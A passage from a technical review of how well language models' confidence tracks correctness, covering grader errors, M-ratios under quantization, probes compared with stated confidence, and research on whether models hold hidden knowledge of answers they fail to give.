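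*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the earlier study that supplied the data for three of the models, had already shown signs of this problem. In it, Cacioli checked 1,200 grades by hand and found that the grader missed 30.1% of matches. Incomplete lists of accepted answers caused 57% of these misses and wordy answers 32%. He argued that the errors would not change the ordering of conditions, because the same questions would produce the same wordy answers at every temperature. That argument may hold for comparisons between temperatures, but it does not apply to comparisons between models.

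A confidence measure can rise or fall when the grader fails to recognize correct answers. Suppose the grader in the worked example misses 20 of the 60 correct answers, and measured accuracy falls to 40%. If the misses are spread evenly across the confidence levels, metacognitive information drops from 15% to 7%. If instead the grader misses 14 medium-confidence and all 6 low-confidence correct answers, but no high-confidence ones, metacognitive information rises to 51%. The second case could easily arise if unusual or long-winded answers also have lower token probabilities. The model would then look less accurate but much better at judging itself, only because the grader missed correct answers with unfamiliar phrasing.

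A large sample does not remove the error, because the error is the same on every run. Finding it requires checking answers by hand, separately for each model, with enough answers at each confidence level to see whether the misses cluster.

### Slopes, subjects, temperature and withheld answers

The z-ROC slopes, which compare the spread of confidence scores for wrong answers with the spread for correct ones, run from 0.78 to 1.18 in the third version. Cacioli treats the slope as a genuine property of each model, but it also depends heavily on the analysis. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* put the slopes of Mistral, Llama 3 Instruct and the Llama 3 base model at 0.57, 0.63 and 0.78. The second version of the later study used the same answers and gave 0.81, 0.86 and 1.18, so the base model's slope went from below 1 to above it. The earlier analysis used 20 bins of equal width, some of which held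 very few answers, while the later one used eight bins with equal numbers of answers. Mistral's AUROC also rose, from 0.71 to 0.86, although the earlier paper had described that measure as robust to the choice of bins.

The second version reported several further results. They rest on the old grades, so their sizes are provisional.

Confidence was most informative on arts and literature for all four models. It was least informative on science and technology for three of them and on geography for Gemma. For Llama 3 Instruct, metacognitive information was 0.33 on arts and 0.16 on science, while Mistral's values for the four subjects ranged from 0.29 to 0.34. A user who set one confidence threshold for Llama based on its average would get less protection from wrong answers on science questions than expected. However, the lists of accepted answers may be more complete for novelists than for chemical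 terms, which would produce the same pattern in the data.

Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, metacognitive information changed by at most 0.025 for three models and by 0.10 for the Llama base model. For those three models, a lower temperature gives the user more correct answers without making the wrong ones easier to spot. The old grades are less of a problem for this result than for the others, because each comparison is within one model.

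In practice, a user could withhold the less confident half of the answers, which raised accuracy on the rest from 43% to 71% for Mistral, from 43% to 68% for the Llama base model, and from 60% to 77% for Gemma. Gemma gained least but remained the most accurate, so it would be the best choice of the three. The gain had a rank correlation of 0.8 with metacognitive information, but with only four models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six. A grader that marks correct low-confidence answers as wrong would also exaggerate these gains, because withholding those answers would appear to remove errors.

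### M-ratios and quantization

Cacioli's withdrawal also affects a follow-up that used the old method. Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one with roughly 5 bits per weight and one with 16.

| Subject | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | Type-2 AUROC, 5-bit | Type-2 AUROC, 16-bit |
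|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts moved from the lowest M-ratio to the highest, while the subjects' AUROC ranking stayed the same. The paper concludes that quantization changes how the model's metacognitive efficiency varies across subjects, but not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

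These M-ratios are open to the same objection that led Cacioli to withdraw the others. The answers are free text, and the analysis sorts their log-probabilities into eight bins and treats correctness as the stimulus. The reported values confirm that $d'$ is measuring confidence here. If the confidence scores for correct and incorrect answers followed two bell curves of equal width, each $d'$ would imply an AUROC, and all eight implied values are within 0.03 of the AUROCs in the table. For arts in the 5-bit version, for example, a $d'$ of 0.89 implies an AUROC of 0.74, and the observed value is 0.71.

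The M-ratios also center on 1, as the objection predicts. The eight in the table average 1.00, and another 20 that the study reports for the 16-bit model and four further-trained copies of it average 1.01. Individual values are far from 1 because the denominators are small, between 0.37 and 0.89, and each subject has only 581 to 956 questions. Sampling error in the numerator and denominator could produce much of the reshuffling without any effect of quantization. The stable order of the AUROCs is also weaker evidence than it seems, since arts, history and geography lie within 0.012 of each other in the 16-bit version.

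The study began as an attempt to improve the model's confidence in its weakest subject. Cacioli chose science because its M-ratio, since withdrawn, was 0.79, against 0.96 to 1.20 in the other subjects. He trained the model on 651 science examples meant to raise its confidence when it was right. Meta-d′ on science did not improve, which Cacioli attributes to the change of format between diagnosis and test. But science also had the lowest AUROC in both formats, so a sounder diagnosis would have led to the same choice. A simpler explanation is that the test could not detect a moderate effect. When Cacioli compared the science training with the same amount of training spread over all subjects, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d′ on science ran from −0.46 to 0.42, which is very wide given that meta-d′ was only 0.66 before any training.

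## Probes and verbalized confidence on the same answers

Researchers score a probe and a model's verbalized confidence on the same answers to find out how much the model registers about its own correctness but does not report. The difference between the two scores is the probe–report gap.

### The procedure

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their choices illustrate most of the steps.

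1. Let the model answer questions with known answers. Xi and colleagues took 1,000 test questions from each of four sets and sampled ten answers to each question.
2. Grade the answers. A larger model compared each one with the reference answer, and the team checked some of the grades by hand.
3. Record the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. The team used the last token before the answer, after the reasoning had ended.
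4. Train a probe for correctness on separate questions. The team used about 10,000 trivia questions and chose the layer on a further set of trivia questions.
5. Ask the model for its confidence. Here it wrote a number from 1 to 100 after each answer.
6. Calculate the calibration error and AUROC of both signals on the same held-out answers.
7. Put an interval around the difference. Draw questions at random with replacement, keep all answers to each drawn question along with both of their scores, and recalculate the difference. The middle 95% of several thousand repetitions is the interval.

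Splitting and resampling should keep all answers to a question together. If answers to one question appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can learn that the model usually gets that question wrong, and it will look better than it is. Answers to the same question also tend to be right or wrong together, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. When graded answers are scarce, a researcher can divide the questions into groups, train one probe with each group left out, and use that probe to score the answers to the questions left out. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a similar five-part split of 3,000 trivia answers to compare layers and tokens.

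The token at which a probe reads the hidden state determines how much text the probe can use. Xi and colleagues read the hidden state before the model answers, but the model states its confidence afterward, so the stated confidence can draw on slightly more text. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt that asks for confidence, so the probe and the stated confidence follow the same text. It compares the two both before and after the model answers. On mathematics, the probe's AUROC was higher than the stated confidence's by 0.05 before the answer and 0.07 after it.

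### The worked table with a probe added

Suppose a probe rates the same 100 answers as the report in the earlier example, also as high, medium or low.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, 60 correct answers | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Report, 40 wrong answers | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Probe, 60 correct answers | 48 | 9 | 3 |
| Probe, 40 wrong answers | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The probe rates the correct answer higher in 1,944 of the 2,400 correct-wrong pairs and ties in 372. Counting each tie as half, its type-2 AUROC is (1,944 + 186)/2,400 = 0.89, against 0.74 for the report. At the probe's three levels, 92%, 43% and 11% of the answers are correct. Knowing the level reduces the uncertainty about correctness from 0.971 to 0.546 bits, so the probe provides 0.425 bits of information, against 0.145 for the report.

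By this measure, the report thus carries about a third as much information as the probe. This fraction is only an illustration, not an established index, and it changes with the measure. Using AUROC above chance, it would be 62%, since the report scores 0.24 above chance and the probe 0.39. The report may also contain information that the probe lacks. If the two signals catch different errors, using both will work better than using the probe alone. Checking this requires both ratings for each answer, not just the totals.

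The gap of 0.15 is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 answers, each to a different question. If the sampling errors of the two AUROCs were unrelated, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 0.03 to 0.26. In practice, a sample with many obvious mistakes raises both AUROCs, so part of the error cancels when the researcher compares the signals on the same answers. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to 0.06 to 0.23.

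### Factual questions

Xi and colleagues found that the probe had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than the stated confidence for both models on all four question sets. The table gives the results for Qwen.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
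| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |

The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, yet its calibration error was no higher on EntityQuestions, where the model's accuracy was 46 points lower. The figures imply that the model's stated confidence fell by only about 10 points on average, so its calibration error tripled.

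The SimpleQA result is weaker than it looks from its calibration figures. Only about 7% of answers were correct, so a constant rating of 7% would have had almost no calibration error. The two AUROC values differ by 0.08, and with so few correct answers, each has a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.05.

### Forecasting and mathematics

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to forecast news events. The model answered 302 questions ten times each and stated a probability every time. A probe that combined hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The two ranked the answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were less well calibrated because those above 0.5 were too high.

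The calibration gap persisted on other news sources. On sports news, the probe's calibration error was 0.064 and the stated probability's was 0.089, a gap about half the size of the original. On questions from Al Jazeera, the errors were 0.140 and 0.178, so the probe was better calibrated than the stated probability but still not well calibrated. The stated probability's AUROC also fell to 0.587 on these questions.

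The same paper repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models without training them to forecast.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Here the probes also ranked answers better than verbalized confidence did. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in its reasoning, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote a probability there, so the probes could have picked up on this text. Among answers without such text, the probes' AUROC advantage was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (interval −0.006 to 0.111) and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (interval 0.069 to 0.149), so only the advantage for GLM-4.5-Air is clearly above zero.

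A test on competition mathematics used a Qwen3-8B model trained to state calibrated confidence. On 580 answers, the probe's calibration error was 0.143, while the stated confidence had an error of 0.125 after rescaling. The probe still ranked the answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929, followed by a token-probability score at 0.865.

### How the report depends on the prompt

A measured gap between a probe and a model's stated confidence is specific to the prompt format used to ask for that confidence. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, three prompt formats produced ratings that barely agreed, so switching formats would have meant comparing the probe with a largely different confidence ranking. Their comparison on 842 questions used the five-label format. Resolution was 0.032 for the stated confidence, 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for agreement among samples.

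That comparison probably understates what a probe can do. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether its answer was right, and gave them only the prompt. The 842 questions come from 10 of the study's 30 combinations of model and task, because the other 20 lacked at least one usable signal.

The study also shows that pooling results across tasks can hide a gap between the two signals. Across all test questions, the raw stated confidence and the probe's estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.09. Calibrating both signals separately for each model and task raised the correlation to 0.83, mostly because both then reflected how hard each task was. A correlation across tasks of different difficulty is therefore weak evidence that the two signals agree on individual answers.

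Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities instead of a probe. They gave 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families eight classification tasks and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The average correlation between the two signals across questions was 0.135. Averages for each combination of task, model and prompt again agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.48.

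A low correlation does not show which signal is at fault. Smaller base models often rated nearly every answer 8 or 10, so their stated confidence varied too little to correlate with the internal signal. Larger instruction-tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one option, so their internal signal varied too little. Calibration against actual correctness is more informative. By that measure, the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models had an average error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same rating.

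Prompts containing criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks all raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Telling the model to make its ratings reflect its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports the largest gap. Its five main models were right 16–29% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their average token probability. All five models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the result does not hold even for the same models on easier tasks, where stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability.

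Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that their default grader, which read only the first character of the output, could badly underestimate accuracy. When a prompt asked for reasoning first, measured accuracy on a science test fell from 80% to 14%. Regrading the same outputs with a better method recovered nearly all of the loss. An error like this would exaggerate overconfidence, but it is unlikely to explain the MMLU-Pro result. Even if the grader had marked half of the correct answers there wrong, stated confidence would still exceed accuracy by more than 30 points in every model.

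### Giving the report the same grades

Rescaling the stated confidence with the same grades used to train the probe is a simple way to reduce the probe's advantage from that training. Isotonic regression does this by replacing each stated value with the share of correct answers among those with similar stated confidence, without reversing the order of any two values.

Xi and colleagues fitted such a rescaling on TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, it cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's, so the calibration gap on familiar questions disappears. AUROC stayed at 0.825. On the other three question sets, the average calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.274, while the probe's was about 0.06. The rescaling matched a stated confidence of "95" to Qwen's accuracy on a question set where it is right 73% of the time, so its estimates were far too high on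 harder questions.

Rescaling the forecaster's verbalized confidence would probably close most of the calibration gap on similar questions, because that confidence already ranks answers as well as the probe does. On mathematics, rescaling reverses the gap, as described above.

Rebalancing the data can give the probe another advantage. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any dataset. The probe trained on data with this balance, but the language model had no information about it. This may explain some of the probe's calibration advantage, which was 0.17 to 0.20 on factual recall and logical reasoning. It should not explain the AUROC advantage, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers.

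As a stricter check, Xi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the grades without hidden states, using only the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the token probability and the stated confidence. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, well below the probe's 0.948. On the other question sets it averaged 0.697, slightly worse than the stated confidence alone. Training on the grades is therefore not enough by itself to reproduce the probe's ranking.

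That classifier did not use the text of the question, however. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the question alone. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual task, it did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became informative. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a probe detects anything specific to the model.

Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen directly on the grades of its own trivia answers, using a published method, ConfTuner, to improve its stated confidence. The AUROC of that confidence rose to 0.913 on TriviaQA. On the other three sets it averaged 0.815, compared with 0.795 for the probe on the original model. This small lead is weak evidence that the trained confidence reports beat the probe, because the trained model's answers differ a little from the original's and ConfTuner ran only once. But most of the ranking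 gap disappeared once the stated confidence was trained, as the probe had been. The original gap therefore describes how Qwen reports confidence by default, and is little evidence of how well it could learn to report it.

### Choosing the layer on the test data

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best test result will overstate the probe's performance. Suppose 20 layers are equally good and the AUROC estimate for each has an independent sampling error of 0.02. On average, the best one will look about 0.037 better than it is. Neighboring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still matter when the gap between the probe and verbalized confidence is only 0.05.

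*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe study of diffusion language models, reports the highest AUROC across layers and states that it used no extra held-out data to choose the layer. The forecaster study trained probes at 36 layers, with three ways of combining tokens and seven stopping points, and evaluated every combination on the test questions. Its main probe, at layer 21, was the best of these. Even with the advantage of being the best on the test questions, the probe only matched the verbalized confidence on AUROC, so the conclusion about ranking stands. The size of the calibration gap on the main test is less certain, but the probe was also better calibrated on the sports and Al Jazeera questions, which were not used in that comparison of probes. The two GLM probes don't have this advantage because the team chose them on validation data.

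Xi and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe settings matters. For each model, they took the 40 settings that did about equally well on the trivia validation questions and found the worst result among them on each of the other datasets. For Qwen, the worst calibration errors were 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. The errors for verbalized confidence were far higher, at 0.529, 0.436 and 0.661, so a lucky choice of layer cannot explain the calibration gap.

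### Missing and repeated ratings

A probe gives a score for almost every answer, but a model may fail to state its confidence in a form that software can read. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that with one rewording of the task, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's answers on a sentiment test had readable confidence ratings. Comparing those few ratings with a probe's scores on all answers would be meaningless.

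In the study by Xi and colleagues, Qwen gave a readable rating for 98% of its answers on TriviaQA and 72% on NQ-open. The team then kept only the questions for which every method had at least five usable ratings out of ten, which left 690 of the 1,000 NQ-open questions. On these, reported confidence had a calibration error of 0.423 and an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.067 and 0.834 for the probe. Both gaps are nearly the same as on the full set, so missing ratings do not explain them.

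Repeated ratings are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap, because they create ties that lower the report's AUROC but not the probe's. The worked table avoids this problem because both signals have three levels. If Qwen's probe scores on TriviaQA followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.948 would put their centers 2.3 standard deviations apart. Rounding the scores to two levels, with the cut halfway between the centers, would lower the AUROC to 0.87, still above the report's 0.825. If the top level instead held 80% of the answers, the AUROC would be about 0.82, and there would be no gap. Whether ties could explain the whole gap therefore depends on how often Qwen repeats its most common ratings.

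### Hard questions and wrong answers

A signal can reach a high AUROC by tracking how hard each question is for the model. To remove this effect, Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, using only questions that Qwen sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Over 1,019 such questions, the AUROC was 0.650 for the probe and 0.596 for the stated confidence. This gap is about half as large as the gap on all answers. The probe was hardly better than counting how often the model gave each answer, which scored 0.637. For Ministral, counting scored 0.669, the probe 0.637, and the stated confidence 0.544.

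*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* accounts for question difficulty differently, by adding it to a baseline of easily computed signals such as answer length and token probability. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to this baseline in comparisons across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

A signal that tracks how hard a question is, whatever its source, is useful for deciding which answers to check but much less useful for choosing among several answers to one question. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Qwen to each TriviaQA question and kept the one that the probe rated highest, which was right 77.8% of the time. Taking the most common answer gave 77.1%. A perfect choice would have given 87.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

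The probe also does little to catch errors that a model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still rated that answer at 0.67 on average.

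## Hidden knowledge of answers the model does not give

To show that a model has knowledge of an answer it doesn't give, a researcher has to test whether the model's internal signals favor that answer over the alternatives, not just whether they mark the answer it gave as doubtful.

Liu and colleagues (2023) classified the mismatches between probes and a model's direct answers. They used "confabulation" for cases where the direct answer was confident and wrong while the probe's prediction was uncertain, and "deception" for cases where the probe's prediction was confident and right while the answer was confident and wrong, though they made no claim about intent. They found few confident contradictions between probes and direct answers, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

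The direct answers also contained information that the probes missed. On science questions, GPT-J's direct answers were right 84.1% of the time and its probe 88.6%, while a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. Confident contradictions were most common in a dataset that asked whether short claims were true. GPT-J's direct answers there were right 50.4% of the time, about what a model would score by giving every claim the same answer. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the pattern.

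### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that involves the right answer directly. For a question $q$, take a set $A$ of correct answers, which are different wordings of the same name, and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ gives every candidate a number. The model's knowledge, according to $S$, is the share of correct-wrong pairs that $S$ ranks the right way:

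$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\right]$$

$K$ is an AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as zero instead of half. A signal that only tracks how hard the question is can't raise $K$, because it gives all the candidate answers the same score.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score has a higher average $K$ over a set of facts than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

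Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so both names are correct.

| Candidate | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot (correct) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mary Ann Evans (correct) | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Jane Austen | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Charlotte Brontë | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

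Two correct and three wrong answers make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Answer probability ranks "George Eliot" above two wrong candidates and "Mary Ann Evans" above none, so $K$ is 2/6 = 0.33. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, for a $K$ of 0.83, and the probe ranks all six correctly, for a $K$ of 1. The probe's $K$ is 20% higher than the best external score's, although the model's most likely answer is "Jane Austen".

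### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to every question, and a larger model from another family graded them. The team added the true answer to the candidate answers for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it.

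The external scores were the probability of the answer, its length-normalized form and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden states. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a significantly higher $K$ than any external score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score in all 12.

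One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo". The official answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared among the samples. Two correct and four wrong candidates were compared in eight pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, while P(True) ranked five correctly. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a $K$ of 1 does not mean the probe was confident in the right answer.

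P(True) got no credit for one of those pairs because it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. Rounding may have caused the tie. All four of its scores above 0.5 match multiples of 1/256 to three decimals, and a common 16-bit number format has that spacing between 0.5 and 1. Counting the tie as half a correct pair would raise $K$ from 0.63 to 0.69. Scores that cluster near 1 will tie this way more often than the probe's scores, so the 40% is worth recomputing with ties counted as half.

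### Answers missing from the samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. This share falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which requires that no correct answer appeared in any wording and that the true answer had a probability below 0.01.

Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the 9% amounts to about 16% of the questions on which every sample was wrong. Randomly ordering as few as 20 candidates would put the true answer first only 5% of the time.

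A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned partly to prefer names that look like database entries. The true answer comes from a database and the competing answers come from the model. In training, the probe's correct examples matched the database's wording exactly, and its wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature, which makes odd outputs more likely. A researcher could test for this preference by adding the true answer from a different question of the same type to the candidates and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

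The study also shows how much the probe's ranking would help in practice. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with several methods of choosing an answer.

| Choice of answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most probable of the samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Sample that the probe ranks highest | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
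| Same, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Gemma had the largest relative gap in $K$, but the probe improved its accuracy by only one point. $K$ can be high when a correct answer ranks above most wrong ones, but the probe selects that answer only if it ranks first. For all three models, choosing a correct answer whenever the samples contain one would help more than adding the missing true answers does, so failing to produce the answer is only part of the problem.

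### Which output-based scores count

The definition covers every external score, but the study tested only three. Gekhman and colleagues argue that one good internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists. That is right about internal scores, but a better external score would shrink or remove the gap. The researchers had also asked the models for verbal scores on several scales, but dropped these because they performed poorly.

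P(True) could probably do better with worked examples or alternative answers in the prompt. Both improved it for Kadavath and colleagues, but the study used one prompt with neither. Comparing the probe with a combination of the three external scores, trained on the same labels, would also be fairer.

Taken literally, though, "every external score" is too large a set. A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so the full list of output probabilities normally determines the last hidden state, apart from its overall size and rounding. An external score computed from those probabilities could therefore reproduce almost any probe on the last layer. The definition is most useful if it limits external scores to those that people would realistically compute, but then the result depends on which scores are included.

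Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give the most direct reason to take outputs seriously. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, for an accuracy of 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But simply subtracting the "NO" token's score from the "YES" token's score, which requires no training, already gave an AUROC of 0.887.

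In signal detection terms, the model had good evidence but an extreme criterion. Shifting the criterion by a single constant, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy to 81%. The probe's advantage over the output score was 0.076 for this model, 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

This explains how a probe can far outperform a model's answers when the outputs hold nearly the same information. It can't explain the gap in $K$, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold. The tasks also differ, because the premises of a logic problem are in the prompt, while the name of a spouse must come from the model's weights. Still, comparing a probe only with the model's answers gives weak evidence of hidden knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for example, measures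 how much more often a probe identifies the right option than the model picks it. The model's fixed preference for one option could produce part of that difference.

Villuri and colleagues also found that output scores can fail badly. When arbitrary letters stood for the two verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model's score had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked almost every pair backward. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters for P(True), with A for correct and B for incorrect. Their P(True) performed far too well for such a reversal, but the letters could have distorted it more mildly. Using the words "correct" and "incorrect" instead would be an easy check.

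Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, report that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among the high-probability candidates in its output distribution. The model does not express this knowledge, but because it is visible in the output distribution, it is not necessarily hidden in the sense of the definition.

### What the probe could have learned from its labels

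Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 labeled questions, while P(True) had no training. They removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts, so the probe can't have memorized the answers. They also trained it mostly on facts the model seemed to know, using one right and one wrong answer to each question. This pushed the probe to tell right from wrong answers to the same question instead of recognizing easy questions. It did almost as well with half as much training data.

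These precautions don't stop a probe from relying on general patterns that make an answer look right. For instance, a Japanese politician's spouse is more likely to have a Japanese name than a Swedish one, and a probe could use this pattern even if the model held no information about the particular marriage.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a near-replication, estimates how much such cues can explain. It used trivia questions for which a model had produced both right and wrong candidate answers. An internal readout picked the right answer 71% of the time. Chance would give 42%, the text alone gave 54%, and agreement among the samples gave 56%. The text therefore accounts for 12 of the readout's 29 points above chance, less than half. The test did not include answers that the model never produced, so it is stronger evidence for the general gap than for the 9% figure.

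Whole sentences leave more room than short names for visible cues to whether an answer is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write out its conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe choosing among four sampled answers picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions. A selector that used only length and format did so for 35, mainly by avoiding answers that the software couldn't read.

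### Recognition and recall

A probe is given the candidate answer, whereas a model answering a question has to find it. P(True) is also given the candidate, so this advantage can't explain the 40% gap between P(True) and the probe. It does matter for the 9% result, which contrasts success at recognizing an answer with failure to recall it. Picking one of 100 candidates takes less than 7 bits of information, while picking one of the world's 8.2 billion people takes about 33. A model could easily have enough information for the first task but not the second.

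Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern when tested on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, recognizing facts at lower levels of coverage than they needed to recall them.

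A model can also still recognize an answer that is no longer correct. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training text to give a fact a new answer, the models produced only the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new. A high score for a candidate answer may therefore mean only that the model's training text paired it with the question's subject.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined what happens between recognition and recall by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy.

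The first token is also a hint. If the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, a "P" makes "Paris" a good guess even for someone who doesn't know the answer. To separate the effect of the hint from recognition of the answer, Sok and colleagues used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. They gave the model either that token or an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability. Four models changed their answers about equally often in both cases, but they continued more confidently from the correct token than from the incorrect one on 60–67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

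So recognition is real but weak, and it did not help much without the answer key. When Llama 3.1 8B searched through 36 possible first characters, it produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions. But it usually continued its own preferred start with even more confidence than the correct one, and the search improved results about as much as ordinary beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once.

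### Other routes to the same answer

A model that never gives an answer in 1,000 direct samples may still give it under another prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) proposes that apparent hidden knowledge is often knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context. The team, three of whom had worked on the original study, counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse order.

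GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. This difference looks larger than it is because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 95% chance on each question would pass all four only 81% of the time. The results on reversed questions avoid this problem. GPT-5 did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer (74% against 83%), but models were generally no worse on reversed questions when they could pick the answer from a list.

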